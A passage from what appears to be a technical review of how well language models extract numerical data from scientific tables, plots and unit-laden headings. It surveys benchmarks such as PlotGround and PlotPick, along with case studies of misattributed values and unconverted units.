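The models differed much more in which rows they extracted. One table listed 26 methods with their accuracy on a dataset called Penn94. Three models returned all 26, while the other three returned the same 17 and skipped nine variants, such as methods trained on small batches of data. Every number the models returned matched the one a human had copied. The three models that skipped rows had probably misclassified the variants as ablations, which Ritzert had told them to ignore.

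The whole system shows the same pattern, with 99.2% precision and 63.9% recall on ten papers that Ritzert had annotated by hand, excluding rows already known to be incompatible. It missed most of the remaining results because it wrongly classified them as not fitting the leaderboard's rules.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than a check against the source, because all six could misread a table in the same way. The input was also unusually clean, since LaTeX marks the boundary of every cell and can mark merged cells. Ritzert attributes the reliable copying to 2026 models, but one of the six was Llama 3.3, from December 2024, so the clean input may explain much of the reliability.

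Yang and colleagues found errors in 14% of Qwen3-8B's responses, which is compatible with these findings because they counted whole responses instead of single numbers. If a response quotes 30 values and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or 14%. They don't report how many values a typical response quoted.

### Which study condition goes in the record?

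Choosing rows gets harder when the researcher wants only certain comparisons from each paper. *Evaluating LLM-Based Extraction of Meta-Analytic Data from Scientific Papers* (Gulikers, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Delft, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and two versions of Gemini 3.1 on 56 papers about robots that teach people. A published meta-analysis had taken 193 rows of data from these papers. Each row described one group of learners and one test, and had fields for the number of participants and for the average score and standard deviation before and after the lessons.

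In the 19 papers whose values were in tables, F1 ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, depending on the model and the input format (the PDF, a Markdown version, or the PDF with cropped images of tables and figures). Claude Opus 4.6 with Markdown gave the best result for tables, but Markdown wasn't better for every model. Gulikers compared the scores paper by paper across all the papers and found no statistically significant differences between input formats.

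Telling the models which rows to fill in made a far greater difference. Gulikers picked 17 papers for which the models had repeatedly returned the wrong rows, and reran them with a list of the wanted groups, tests and comparisons. F1 rose from 0.40–0.48 to 0.77–0.89, improving for every combination of model and input. The models could evidently read many of the numbers they had failed to return the first time.

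The gain would be smaller in an average paper, because Gulikers chose these papers for their wrong rows. Gulikers also thinks the original instructions encouraged the models to return too many rows by asking for every eligible combination of group and test, along with many descriptive details.

Some of the unwanted rows contained valid data. For example, a model might include a follow-up test from several weeks later that the meta-analysts had left out. The scoring counts this as an error, although the model hasn't misread the paper. Other rows treated the scores from before the lessons as a separate group of learners, which is a misunderstanding of the study.

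Two cases resemble the problems with merged and blank cells. In one paper, a single pre-lesson score applied to two rows, but the models often entered it in only one. In another, a table held so many averages and standard deviations that the models failed to pick out many of the right ones.

The scoring probably missed some misattributed values. Like RNSS, it paired rows by their numbers and ignored group names, so it would have counted values swapped between the robot and control groups as correct.

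People also take numbers from the wrong cell. While checking the original meta-analysis, Gulikers found errors in 14 of its 965 cells. Two of them came from swapped rows, which exchanged the numbers for the 13 learners taught by one system with those for the 10 taught by another.

### The right number for the wrong thing

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same kind of mistake three times, recording the lattice constant of a precipitate as that of the alloy containing it. Precipitates are small particles of another compound that form inside a metal and have their own crystal structure. One case was the chromium carbide value of 10.9 Å that Liu, Booth and colleagues found in an alloy's record. From another paper, the model gave an alloy of iron and chromium the lattice constant of particles made of nickel, titanium and silicon. From a third paper, it gave an alloy a lattice constant of 11.303 Å that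 belonged to particles of Ti₂Ni.

These values stood out because they were about three times the normal lattice constant for such alloys. The Burgers vector was less noticeable. The paper gave its length as 0.255 nm and didn't report a lattice constant. Claude converted the number correctly to 2.55 Å but put it in the lattice constant field. Alloys of this family usually have a face-centred cubic structure, in which the lattice constant is √2 times the length of the Burgers vector. That would make the lattice constant about 3.61 Å here, so the recorded value would be 29% too low.

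The model made these errors even though it could identify the quantities correctly. When the researchers had it evaluate its records against the papers, its comments correctly described 10.9 Å as the carbide's lattice constant and 0.255 nm as a Burgers vector.

Liu, Booth and colleagues don't say whether these numbers came from tables or prose, but another of their cases did involve a table. Two alloys of aluminium, cobalt, iron and nickel each contained a mixture of two crystal structures, and the paper's table listed a lattice constant for each structure. Claude didn't match the constants to the right structures. The record format may have contributed, because it had one field for the lattice constant and another for all the structures, with no obvious way to pair them. Mistakes of this kind were the main reason that precision for lattice constants in the seven training papers was 0.91,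 while precision for the alloys' compositions was perfect.

### Where table errors are now

When a current model extracts data from a cleanly formatted table, most errors seem to come from deciding which rows belong in the dataset, which group or material a row describes, and which property a column contains. Copying the digits is probably no longer the main difficulty. *Automatically Extracting Scientific Metrics with LLMs* (Duan and Guerzhoy) reports a similar problem in extracting accuracy scores from 200 papers on image recognition, where ambiguous references to datasets were one cause of errors.

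This conclusion depends on the table being converted to text correctly, which software now does well but not perfectly. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests, among other things, whether values stay with the right headings. Its scoring is meant to deduct at least ten points out of 100 for an error as serious as swapping two column headings. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.1 on tables and Gemini 4 scored 92.8. A product from LlamaIndex, the company that created the test, scored highest at 94.6.

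A score of 94 could mean that about one page in 17 was completely wrong, or that more than half the pages contained one serious error. The test also relies heavily on business documents such as financial statements and insurance filings, so the scores may not apply to scientific tables.

If the tables are available in XML, HTML or LaTeX, the model could name a row and column, and ordinary code could fetch the number from that cell. This would prevent copying errors, but models already copy numbers well, and the model could still name the wrong row. The results from Delft suggest that listing the wanted groups, materials and properties before extraction would help more, though someone would have to look at each paper first.

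## Reading values off plots

A plot shows values as the positions of marks instead of printing them as a table does, so the reader has to convert each position back into a number. Researchers call this plot digitization. In the running example, the paper also plots the lattice constants of alloys A and B, and a model using the plot read alloy A's value as 0.315 nm instead of 0.319 nm.

### From a position to a number

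People usually digitize a plot with a program such as WebPlotDigitizer, in which they click on the axes and then on each mark. There are five steps:

1. Find the right panel, since one figure may contain a dozen plots.
2. Identify the series by matching its colour or marker to the legend.
3. Calibrate the axis by noting the values and pixel positions of two ticks.
4. Locate the mark and note its pixel position along the same axis.
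5. Interpolate between the ticks to get the value.

On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal differences. If a tick with value v₁ is at pixel p₁ and a tick with value v₂ is at pixel p₂, a mark at pixel p has the value

v = v₁ + (v₂ − v₁) × (p − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

Suppose the tick for 0.310 nm is 100 pixels above the bottom of the image, the tick for 0.330 nm is at 500 pixels, and alloy A's point is at 280. The value is 0.310 + 0.020 × 180/400 = 0.319 nm. A wrong reading of 0.315 nm would put the point at 200 pixels, 80 pixels too low. Anyone comparing that position with the plot would notice the error, but the relative error is only 1.3% because the axis starts at 0.310 nm instead of zero.

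On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, and the formula becomes

v = v₁ × (v₂ / v₁)^((p − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁))

On a logarithmic axis, a mark halfway between 100 and 1,000 has the value 100 × 10^0.5 ≈ 316. Reading the axis as linear would give 550, which is 74% too high.

The two kinds of axis also respond differently to a small slip. If a log axis has 200 pixels per decade (a factor of ten), placing a mark 5 pixels too high multiplies the value by 10^(5/200) = 1.059, wherever the mark is. On a linear axis that covers 0 to 100 in 200 pixels, the same slip always adds 2.5 units, so the relative error depends on the value:

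| True value | Error on the linear axis | Error on the log axis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 25% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 250% | 5.9% |

On this log axis, a reading must be within about 4 pixels of the correct position to be accurate to 5%, and within 2 pixels to be accurate to 2%.

Calibration mistakes do more damage than mistakes in locating a mark, because they affect every value in the panel. If someone misreads the 0.310 tick as 0.300, the value for alloy A becomes 0.3135 nm, and the value for alloy B becomes 0.321 nm instead of the true 0.324 nm.

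A vision-language model can write "0.315" straight after receiving the image, without following any of these steps. If the value is wrong, the answer doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong series, misread a tick or misjudged a height. In *PlotChain*, Ravishankara (2026) tries to separate these causes using 450 computer-drawn engineering plots with both intermediate and final answers.

### PlotGround: reading real figures

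Most earlier tests used program-generated charts or covered only a few types of chart. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used figures from bioRxiv, a site where biologists post preprints. Biologists often deposit the data behind their figures, so the researchers could compute the right answers from spreadsheets.

They began with 10,540 preprints from 2025 that came with at least one supplementary table. Claude Code, an AI agent that can open files and run programs, matched figures to tables. For a random sample of 7,487 papers, it examined one match per paper, panel by panel. It kept a panel only if simple operations on the table's values, such as averaging or taking a logarithm, would reproduce the plotted values, and if labels in the figure and the table showed which mark belonged to which row. It rejected panels that printed the exact values. Of the 22,541 panels, 3,894 (17%)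 passed.

The agent wrote 1,205 questions, each asking for one number, such as the height of a particular bar. Four people read every value off the figures with WebPlotDigitizer. A fifth person investigated 131 questions where the reading differed from the computed answer by more than 2%, the target was unclear, or the figure was hard to read. The final set had 1,119 questions from 1,066 papers.

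Each model received a question and the whole figure, reduced if necessary so that its longer side was at most 1,600 pixels. The table shows the share of answers within each tolerance:

| Model | Within 5% | Within 2% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.8% | 65.5% |
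| Qwen3.8 Max | 77.9% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.1% | 60.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.4% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 38.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| Inkling | 50.3% | 32.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 50.3% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 47.0% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp | 28.6% | 17.0% |

Even the best model was off by more than 5% on one question in eight, and by more than 2% on about one in four. The human reviewers did better: their readings were within 2% of the computed answer for 1,074 of the 1,205 original questions (89%), even though some of those questions turned out to be faulty. Part of the gap may be because the reviewers could presumably zoom in on the images.

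More expensive models weren't reliably more accurate. GPT-5.6 Luna cost about a tenth of a cent per question, while Kimi K3 cost more than eight cents and scored 21 points lower.

Of the questions, 38% were about bar charts, 24% about volcano plots and 16% about scatter plots. In a volcano plot, each point is usually a gene. Its horizontal position shows how much the gene's activity changed, and its vertical position shows how strong the statistical evidence for the change is. Among the five most common chart types, every model did worst on either scatter plots or volcano plots. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble finding the labelled point among many others.

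A 5% tolerance can also allow very large errors on a volcano plot, because the vertical axis usually shows logarithms. In one question, the model must read a gene's value of −log₁₀(FDR), where FDR is a measure of statistical significance, and the correct answer is 46.86. An answer of 49.2 would be marked correct, but the FDR would be wrong by a factor of about 220.

### Log axes and round numbers

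Zhang, Li and colleagues examined some of the wrong answers and found two common patterns, one of which involved logarithmic axes. The models generally identified an axis as logarithmic but were poor at converting positions between the labelled ticks into values. In one case, a model answered 300 when the true value was 252.59, an error of 19%. On an axis with 200 pixels per decade, those two values would be only 15 pixels apart.

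Models also tended to answer with a number printed on the axis. One horizontal bar chart had ticks labelled 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the bar in question extended clearly past the last tick, to 4.99. Eight of the sixteen models answered exactly 4, which is 20% too low. Three answered 5, one answered 4.2, one answered 4.5, and the other three were further off, with answers as high as 40.

The models share the error of returning the nearest axis tick instead of the plotted value, so averaging their answers wouldn't remove it. Accuracy also depends partly on luck, because a model that always returns the nearest tick will look precise when the true values happen to fall near ticks. In a database, the same error could make different materials appear to have identical values.

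Models can avoid some of these errors by measuring positions in the plot. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 the papers' figures and text and let it use code. The agent repeatedly cropped and enlarged the relevant panel, and in most runs it measured pixel positions. It answered 90.0% of 500 reworded questions within 5%, and the median error among those answers was 0.39%. It did better still with the source data. The same model had scored 74.4% in the main test, but the wording, image sizes and available text all differed, so measurement may not explain the whole improvement. The agent cost about 41 cents per question, roughly 65 times as much as a single reading.

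### How far the PlotGround results apply

The scores probably overstate how well these models would read an ordinary figure. The agent that wrote the questions chose the clearest target in each panel, favouring large marks with space around them. It also read each target off the figure and dropped the question if its reading differed from the computed value by 15% or more. This check was meant to catch figures matched to the wrong table, but it would also have removed some figures that Claude badly misread.

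The test covers only biology preprints with deposited data, and fields that use more log axes or more crowded plots could be harder. The model also reads only one value per question, from a mark named in the question. Extracting a stress–strain curve requires reading dozens of points from the same line, and the model has to choose where to take them.

The sixteen models don't include GPT-6 or Gemini 4. The nearest evidence for those comes from Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), which has 161 questions about scientific images and lets models run code and inspect the images with tools. Gemini 4 Carbon did best, answering 103 correctly in all three attempts (64%), and GPT-6 Astra answered 101. The questions test whether a model can interpret the evidence in an image, so the scores don't show how precisely these models read an axis. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as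 GPT-6.1 Sol but had nearly the same score, so more inspection didn't necessarily help.

### Extracting a whole chart

In a preliminary experiment for *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, He, Peng and colleagues (2026) drew 50 charts twice, once with the value printed beside each mark and once without. When asked for the full table of values, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average relative error of 1.3% with the printed values and 7.2% without. A test that uses charts with printed values therefore largely measures how well a model reads text.

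In another experiment, the same model produced a table with the right rows and columns for 194 of 200 charts. Wrong values in such a table are harder to notice than a missing row, because a value that is 7% too high looks like any other number.

The main test by He, Peng and colleagues had 3,600 charts without printed values, most of them computer-drawn. They divided each error by the largest value in the chart, so an error of six units is 6% on a chart whose largest value is 100. The best existing model they tested, GLM-4.5V, had an average error of 5.94%, compared with 6.72% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13.38% for GPT-4o. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models probably have lower error rates.

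The kinds of failure may be more useful to know about than the rates:

- On line charts with a sudden spike or drop, models often repeated a value or drew a smoother trend than the data showed.
- A bar of height zero often led to errors in its own value and in the ones after it.
- When axis labels were above about 100,000, models often miscounted the digits, which can change a value by a factor of ten.
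- Values near the end of the output were less accurate than those near the beginning.

He, Peng and colleagues think that models may estimate later values partly from those they have already written. That would explain the last pattern and would be a particular problem for long curves.

They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in two stages that resemble the steps a person follows. It first learned to give the coordinates of a single point in an otherwise empty plot, then to turn complete charts into tables. Its average error fell from 16.01% to 4.87%. Without the first stage, the error was 5.94%, so practice with coordinates helped even though the model also trained on 50,000 complete charts.

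### General models and DePlot

Before general models could read charts well, researchers trained specialised ones. DePlot, a 282-million-parameter chart-to-table system from 2022, was trained on computer-drawn charts and on two collections, ChartQA and PlotQA, which consist mainly of bar, line and pie charts. By 2025, general models could do similar work without special training. In *Leveraging Vision Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs for Automated Data Extraction from Plots*, Polak and Morgan (2025) used a series of prompts to find data points with over 90% precision and position errors of about 5% or less. These figures cover only plots with two axes that their method had identified as extractable.

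Carstensen (2026), in *PlotPick*, compared DePlot with nine general vision-language models on charts from PlotQA and ChartX, a newer collection of computer-drawn charts. PlotPick is a free tool that finds the figures in a batch of PDFs and sends them to a model, but the comparison tested the models on their own, with a two-sentence prompt. The F1 score counts a number as correct if it is within the given tolerance of a true value.

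| Model | ChartX, within 5% | PlotQA, within 5% | PlotQA, within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 89.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.1% | 83.2% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93.4% | 74.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2% | 89.0% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 89.0% | 56.7% | 31.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 70.2% | 40.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 84.8% | not tested | not tested |
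| Mistral Small 4 | 80.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Mistral Large 3 | 79.1% | not tested | not tested |
| DePlot | 74.3% | 87.0% | 82.8% |

All nine general models beat DePlot on ChartX, but much of the difference comes from box plots. A box plot summarises a set of measurements with a box from the lower to the upper quartile, a line at the median, and whiskers that show the range. DePlot scored 24.8% on these, while the general models scored 64.2% to 97.3%. DePlot returned only one number per box, as if it were reading a bar chart, so it could have scored at most 32.6% even with perfect readings. On the other five chart types combined, seven of the general models still led by 4.7 to 11.6 points, but the two weakest didn't lead.

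On PlotQA, DePlot performed roughly as well as the two best general models and much better than most of the others, though it had the advantage of training on charts from the same generator. With a 1% tolerance, it tied with Gemini 3 Flash and beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by eight points. An old specialised model can still be more precise than a much larger general one on the kind of chart it was built for, but this is little help with papers that contain other kinds.

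Carstensen's measure, like RNSS, ignores labels, so the scores don't show whether the numbers were matched to the right labels. It also counts digits that occur only in labels, such as years or the 1 in "Q1". These made up 4% to 50% of the "true" numbers in ChartX, depending on the type of chart.

### A scoring mistake that looked like success

The first version of Carstensen's paper claimed that every general model it tested beat DePlot on both collections. The corrected version withdraws the claim because the PlotQA scores were wrong. For a horizontal bar chart, the PlotQA files store the category labels in one field and the bar lengths in another. The scoring program read the same field for every chart, so for 427 of the 529 charts it compared the models' answers with the category labels, which were years.

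The models still scored between 86% and 99% because their tables included the years as row headings, and the program accepted those as the extracted values. The 5% tolerance made false matches more likely. Five per cent of 2010 is about 100, so any number from about 1910 to 2110 would match the year 2010.

Checking labels as well as numbers would probably have exposed the mistake. Nearly every model would have scored close to zero, because the years were expected among the values but appeared among the headings. People investigate scores near zero, but a score of 95% for a strong model looks like the expected result. The same mistake could easily go unnoticed in any test that compares numbers without their labels.

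Simple checks would also have helped, such as comparing a few of the "true" answers with the charts, or scoring a fake reply that contained only the years and seeing it pass. Keeping the models' complete replies helps too. Carstensen had stored them for PlotQA and could score them again, but for the main ChartX results had kept only the numbers from the general models' replies, and so could not add a score that used the labels.

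### Small images and unusual axes

Resolution limits how accurately anyone can read a plot. In the earlier example of an A4 page, the software reduced the image to 924 by 1,307 pixels. Suppose a figure takes up a third of the page's height and has two rows of panels. Each panel is then about 218 pixels tall, and its vertical axis may be only 150 pixels long after leaving room for titles and labels. If that axis covers three decades, each decade gets 50 pixels, and an error of one pixel changes the value by 4.7%. The model would have to place the mark to within about one pixel to stay within a 5% tolerance.

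Cropping the panel from the original figure before sending it avoids this reduction. Enlarging a small image can't restore lost detail, but it might help a model that handles small marks badly. The first version of the PlotPick paper said that enlarging images had improved accuracy by about three points, but Carstensen withdrew the claim because no record of the measurement remained.

Values can be harder to read from old scans than from small images. In the virus papers that Li and colleagues studied, some plots had cut-off axes or scales too blurred to read, which makes calibration impossible. In others, it was unclear whether the scale was linear or logarithmic. The survey *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (2026) also lists closely spaced ticks, small markers and axes that don't start at zero as conditions under which models match a mark to the wrong tick.

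The formula works with any two ticks, even if the axis doesn't start at zero, but a model may judge a bar by its height alone. If alloy A's value appeared as a bar on an axis from 0.310 to 0.330 nm, the bar would reach 45% of the way up. A model that assumed the axis started at zero would calculate 0.45 × 0.330 = 0.149 nm, less than half the true value of 0.319 nm. If an axis has a break, both ticks must be on the same side of the break as the mark. If a plot has two vertical axes, each series must be read against its own axis. A model that chooses the wrong axis can read the position correctly and still return a value for the wrong quantity.

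Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models*, measured how much such designs mislead models. They drew 800 pairs of charts with the same data, where one chart in each pair had a misleading feature, and asked ten models to answer questions on a seven-point scale. The table shows how many points further from the right answer four of the models were, on average, when they received the misleading chart:

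| Model | Upside-down axis | Truncated axis | Two axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.97 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.19 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.18 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

Upside-down axes caused by far the most trouble, and the Gemini models were much less affected than the other two. The models had to make judgments, such as how different two bars were, so a model could answer badly even if it read the individual values correctly. Even so, Mahbub and colleagues tested a remedy that would suit data extraction, in which a model writes down the chart's structure and data, including the range of each axis, before answering. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this reduced the average effect across all eight kinds of misleading design from 0.099 to 0.024 points.

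### Crowded figures and error bars

The right plot and labels are harder to find in figures with many panels. In *Do you "see" what I "see"?*, Evans, Naiman and colleagues (2026) tested small and mid-sized models from three companies on 200 computer-drawn figures. Accuracy generally fell as the number of panels and plotted elements rose, though some models handled extra panels well. Most models also made more mistakes copying vertical-axis labels than horizontal ones, probably because the vertical text is sideways. These mistakes are a problem for data extraction because the vertical label often holds the unit.

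Li and colleagues found that models struggled when several panels shared a single legend. Models also skipped some panels in large figures and overlooked or merged points that were close together. When one curve lies exactly on top of another, the hidden values may not be recoverable from the image, though a vector file might still contain both curves.

It isn't clear how often overlapping marks cause errors, because the main tests include few of them. PlotGround favours uncrowded marks, and He, Peng and colleagues removed charts in which too many marks overlapped. Accuracy is likely to be lower on crowded scatter plots than in either test.

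Error bars, which show the uncertainty or spread around a value, are another gap. Meta-analysts need them to weight each study. They are harder to read accurately than the value itself because their length is a small difference between two positions. Suppose an axis has 10 pixels per unit, the mean is 20 and the error bar extends one unit above it. Misplacing the top of the bar by 2 pixels changes its length by 20%, while misplacing the mean by 2 pixels changes its value by 1%.

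The model also has to find out what an error bar represents, which may be a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval. The answer is usually only in the caption or the methods section. PlotPick prompts the model for the length and type of each error bar, but Carstensen didn't test those answers. PlotGround's questions cover only plotted values and the quartiles and medians of box plots.

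## Unit, scale and conversion errors

The *Guide to the SI* from NIST, the US agency for measurement standards, defines the value of a quantity as a number multiplied by a unit. So 0.319 nm and 3.19 Å are the same value, because an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre. A unit error occurs when the number or the unit changes without a matching change in the other. A model can therefore find the right table cell and copy every digit correctly but still produce a wrong record.

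### How a correct reading becomes a wrong value

The table shows seven ways this can happen, mostly with invented examples:

| Error | In the paper | In the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit replaced without conversion | 0.319 nm | 0.319 Å | 10 times too small |
| Conversion applied twice | 0.319 nm | 31.9 Å | 10 times too large |
| Prefix lost | Conductivity of 2.5 mS/cm | 2.5 S/cm | 1,000 times too large |
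| Unit taken from a neighbouring column | Strength of 850 MPa, beside a stiffness column in GPa | 850 GPa | 1,000 times too large |
| Percentage taken for a fraction | 0.8% | 0.8 | 100 times too large |
| Mass basis taken for molar basis | 6% aluminium by mass | 6% of the atoms | 41% too low |
| Logarithm taken for a plain value | pIC₅₀ of 7.3 | IC₅₀ of 7.3 nM | About 7 times too small |

A pipeline can convert a value twice if two of its steps convert units. For example, if the model converts 0.319 nm to 3.19 Å but leaves "nm" in the unit field, ordinary code then multiplies the value by ten again, giving 31.9. Similarly, if a paper plots the square of the quantity that the database needs, a pipeline can take the square root twice.

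Unconverted percentages are hardest to notice when they are small. In a database that stores efficiencies as fractions, an entry of 74 is obviously a percentage, but 0.8% recorded as 0.8 looks like an efficiency of 80%.

The percentage sign also doesn't show whether a composition is by mass or by number of atoms. One common titanium alloy is 6% aluminium and 4% vanadium by mass, but aluminium makes up 10.2% of its atoms because aluminium atoms are lighter than titanium atoms. Correcting a value that confuses the two requires the whole composition and the atomic masses, because the conversion factor differs from alloy to alloy.

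Mistaking a logarithmic value for a concentration can reverse the ranking of two drugs. IC₅₀ is the concentration of a drug that halves some biological activity, and pIC₅₀ is −log₁₀ of that concentration in moles per litre. A drug with an IC₅₀ of 50 nM has a pIC₅₀ of 7.3, and a much weaker drug with an IC₅₀ of 10,000 nM has a pIC₅₀ of 5. If a model records both pIC₅₀ values as IC₅₀ values in nM, the weaker drug appears stronger because its recorded IC₅₀ is 5 nM and the other drug's is 7.3 nM.

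Some conversions require an operation other than multiplying by a constant. Converting degrees Celsius to kelvins, for example, means adding 273.15. Semiconductor papers sometimes report a band gap, which is an energy, as the wavelength of light with that energy. Dividing about 1,240 by the wavelength in nanometres gives the energy in electronvolts. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools for extracting band gaps but excluded band gaps that papers gave as wavelengths. Recording a standard error as a standard deviation is a related mistake, in which the unit is right but the quantity is wrong.

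Several of these errors occurred in a real database. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to extract the properties of crystals that bend light differently under an applied voltage. Their first pipeline sometimes changed the unit label without converting the number. An early version also turned an electric field of "5 kV/cm" into a temperature of 5 K.

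They later compared 112 values that had passed the pipeline's checks with values copied by hand. Four piezoelectric coefficients, which describe how a crystal deforms in an electric field, were ten times too small. The paper gave them in units of 10⁻¹¹ coulombs per newton (C/N), and the pipeline stored the same numbers as picometres per volt (pm/V). One coulomb per newton equals one metre per volt, so 1 pm/V is 10⁻¹² C/N and the pipeline should have multiplied each number by ten. For example, it stored 10.73 pm/V instead of about 107 pm/V.

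Five stiffness constants were 100 times too small. The paper gave them in units of 10¹¹ newtons per square metre, which is 100 gigapascals, and the conversion left out the factor of 100. All nine errors came from one paper about potassium niobate.

Piezoelectric coefficients for the same crystals can also be wrong by a factor of two, rather than a power of ten. Physicists write some of these coefficients in either of two notations, and for certain coefficients the number in one notation is exactly twice the number in the other. Both numbers have the same unit, so recording the unit correctly wouldn't prevent the error.

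Recognising a symbol isn't enough to choose a conversion. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a check that looked only for a familiar symbol in the model's description of a quantity. The check allowed conversions the pipeline had no basis for and kept those cases from going to a person.

### The heading "k × 10³ (s⁻¹)"

Suppose a table of reaction rates has a column headed "k × 10³ (s⁻¹)", where k is a rate constant and s⁻¹ means "per second". One cell in that column contains 4.2.

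When a table lists 4.2 under a heading that combines k, the factor 10³ and the unit s⁻¹, the heading can be read in two ways. The printed number may be k already multiplied by 1,000, which gives k = 0.0042 s⁻¹. Or the reader may be meant to multiply the printed number by 1,000, which gives k = 4,200 s⁻¹. The two values differ by a factor of a million, or 6 dex. A model that ignores the factor will record 4.2 s⁻¹, which is wrong by a factor of 1,000 under either reading.

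The standard convention supports reading the rate constant k as 0.0042 s⁻¹. NIST treats units like any other term in algebra, so p = 48 kPa can also be written p/kPa = 48, and a column headed "p/kPa" contains plain numbers. In the same way, (k × 10³)/s⁻¹ = 4.2 gives k = 0.0042 s⁻¹. For a value of 4,200 s⁻¹, the heading should be "k/(10³ s⁻¹)" or "k (10³ s⁻¹)", which makes the factor part of the unit.

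The position of the brackets in a heading such as "k × 10³ (s⁻¹)" can change the value by a factor of a million. Text extracted from a PDF may lose their position, and it often loses superscripts too, which would turn the heading into "k x 103 (s-1)".

Many authors don't follow the convention, so readers can't tell from the heading alone which value is correct, but they can often work it out from the rest of the paper. In a simple reaction where k is the only rate constant, half the starting material disappears in 0.693/k seconds. That is 165 seconds if k is 0.0042 s⁻¹, and less than a fifth of a millisecond if k is 4,200 s⁻¹. If the researchers took a sample every minute and watched the reaction slow down, only 0.0042 s⁻¹ makes sense.

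When the paper contains no such evidence, the model should report that the heading is ambiguous. Current models may rarely do this. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, spreadsheet questions that had no supported answer. Some spreadsheets had the same heading over two different columns, and others had two conflicting values for the same fact. A response earned 1 point if the model declined to answer or asked for clarification for the right reason, and half a point if it mentioned the problem but answered anyway. On these two kinds of conflict, no model averaged more than 2.2% of the available points.

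The result with duplicate headings suggests that a model would usually pick one meaning for "k × 10³" and return a number without mentioning the ambiguity, although an ambiguous power of ten is a different problem.

### The alloy study: 327 unreasonable values

The largest published count of likely unit errors comes from the alloy study by Liu, Booth and colleagues. They ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2,267 papers and told it to give lattice constants in ångströms, rounded to three decimal places. The model or its length limit excluded 142 papers, and the rest yielded 1,861 entries with a lattice constant.

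The researchers found 327 physically unreasonable lattice constants, or 18% of the total. Of these, 310 from 166 papers were below 1 Å, which is impossible because neighbouring atoms in a metal are more than 2 Å apart. The other 17, from seven papers, were above 10 Å. The researchers most wanted the 186 entries for as-cast BCC alloys, and 21 of those had values close to 0.3 Å.

Liu and colleagues inspected all seven papers with very large values and a random ten of the 166 with very small ones. Most of the outliers were lattice constants that the papers gave in nanometres or picometres and the model had not converted to ångströms. For example, a value of 319 picometres would become 319 Å.

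At least three of the seven papers with large values involved misattribution, as with the chromium carbide, so the 327 outliers are not all unit errors. Nobody reported inspecting the other 156 papers, which had small values, but unconverted nanometres are the obvious explanation for a value near 0.3.

The model converted units in some cases, including the misrecorded Burgers vector and the lattice constant of one of the misattributed particles, but not in others, even though every request contained the same instruction.

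The record format may have made this worse, because it had a field for the lattice constant but none for its unit. A model that copied "0.319 nm" could not record the "nm". If the format had included fields for the number and unit exactly as printed, 0.319 and "nm" would have been a correct record, and ordinary code could have converted it.

Liu and colleagues describe cases in which asking the model to check its work helped only sometimes. They gave Claude the source paper and its own record and asked whether the record was accurate. Claude had recorded 0.319 and 0.323 Å for two alloys, and it answered that these values were correct in ångströms. The correct values were 3.19 and 3.23 Å. The same kind of check had worked for a carbide and a Burgers vector.

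A possible reason is that the digits in the record matched those on the page. Liu and colleagues write that the first paper reported 3.19 Å, but they also count the case as a failure to convert units, so the paper probably printed 0.319 nm. If so, a check that searches the paper for "0.319" would find it.

Newer models did well on the 46 validation papers. With the improved instructions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet without extended reasoning missed one alloy and got one composition and two lattice constants wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned 41 entries, two of them false, and GPT-5 returned 42, three of them false.

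But those results provide almost no evidence about unit errors. Liu and colleagues left entries with unreasonable lattice constants out of the validation, so they didn't test the newer models on the papers where the older one had failed to convert units. Running the newer models on the 166 papers with values below 1 Å would be a better test.

### The same problem in different units

A controlled experiment shows how much models can differ in handling units. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) wrote 3,600 arithmetic problems with exact answers and restated the quantities in other forms. For 1,000 of them, one restatement used a smaller unit, such as 200 centimetres instead of 2 metres. The question still asked for the answer in the original unit, so the correct answer stayed the same.

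The table shows the share of those 1,000 problems answered correctly. Q4 and Q8 are versions of the same model that store its parameters with different precision.

| Model | Original unit | Smaller unit |
|---|---|---|
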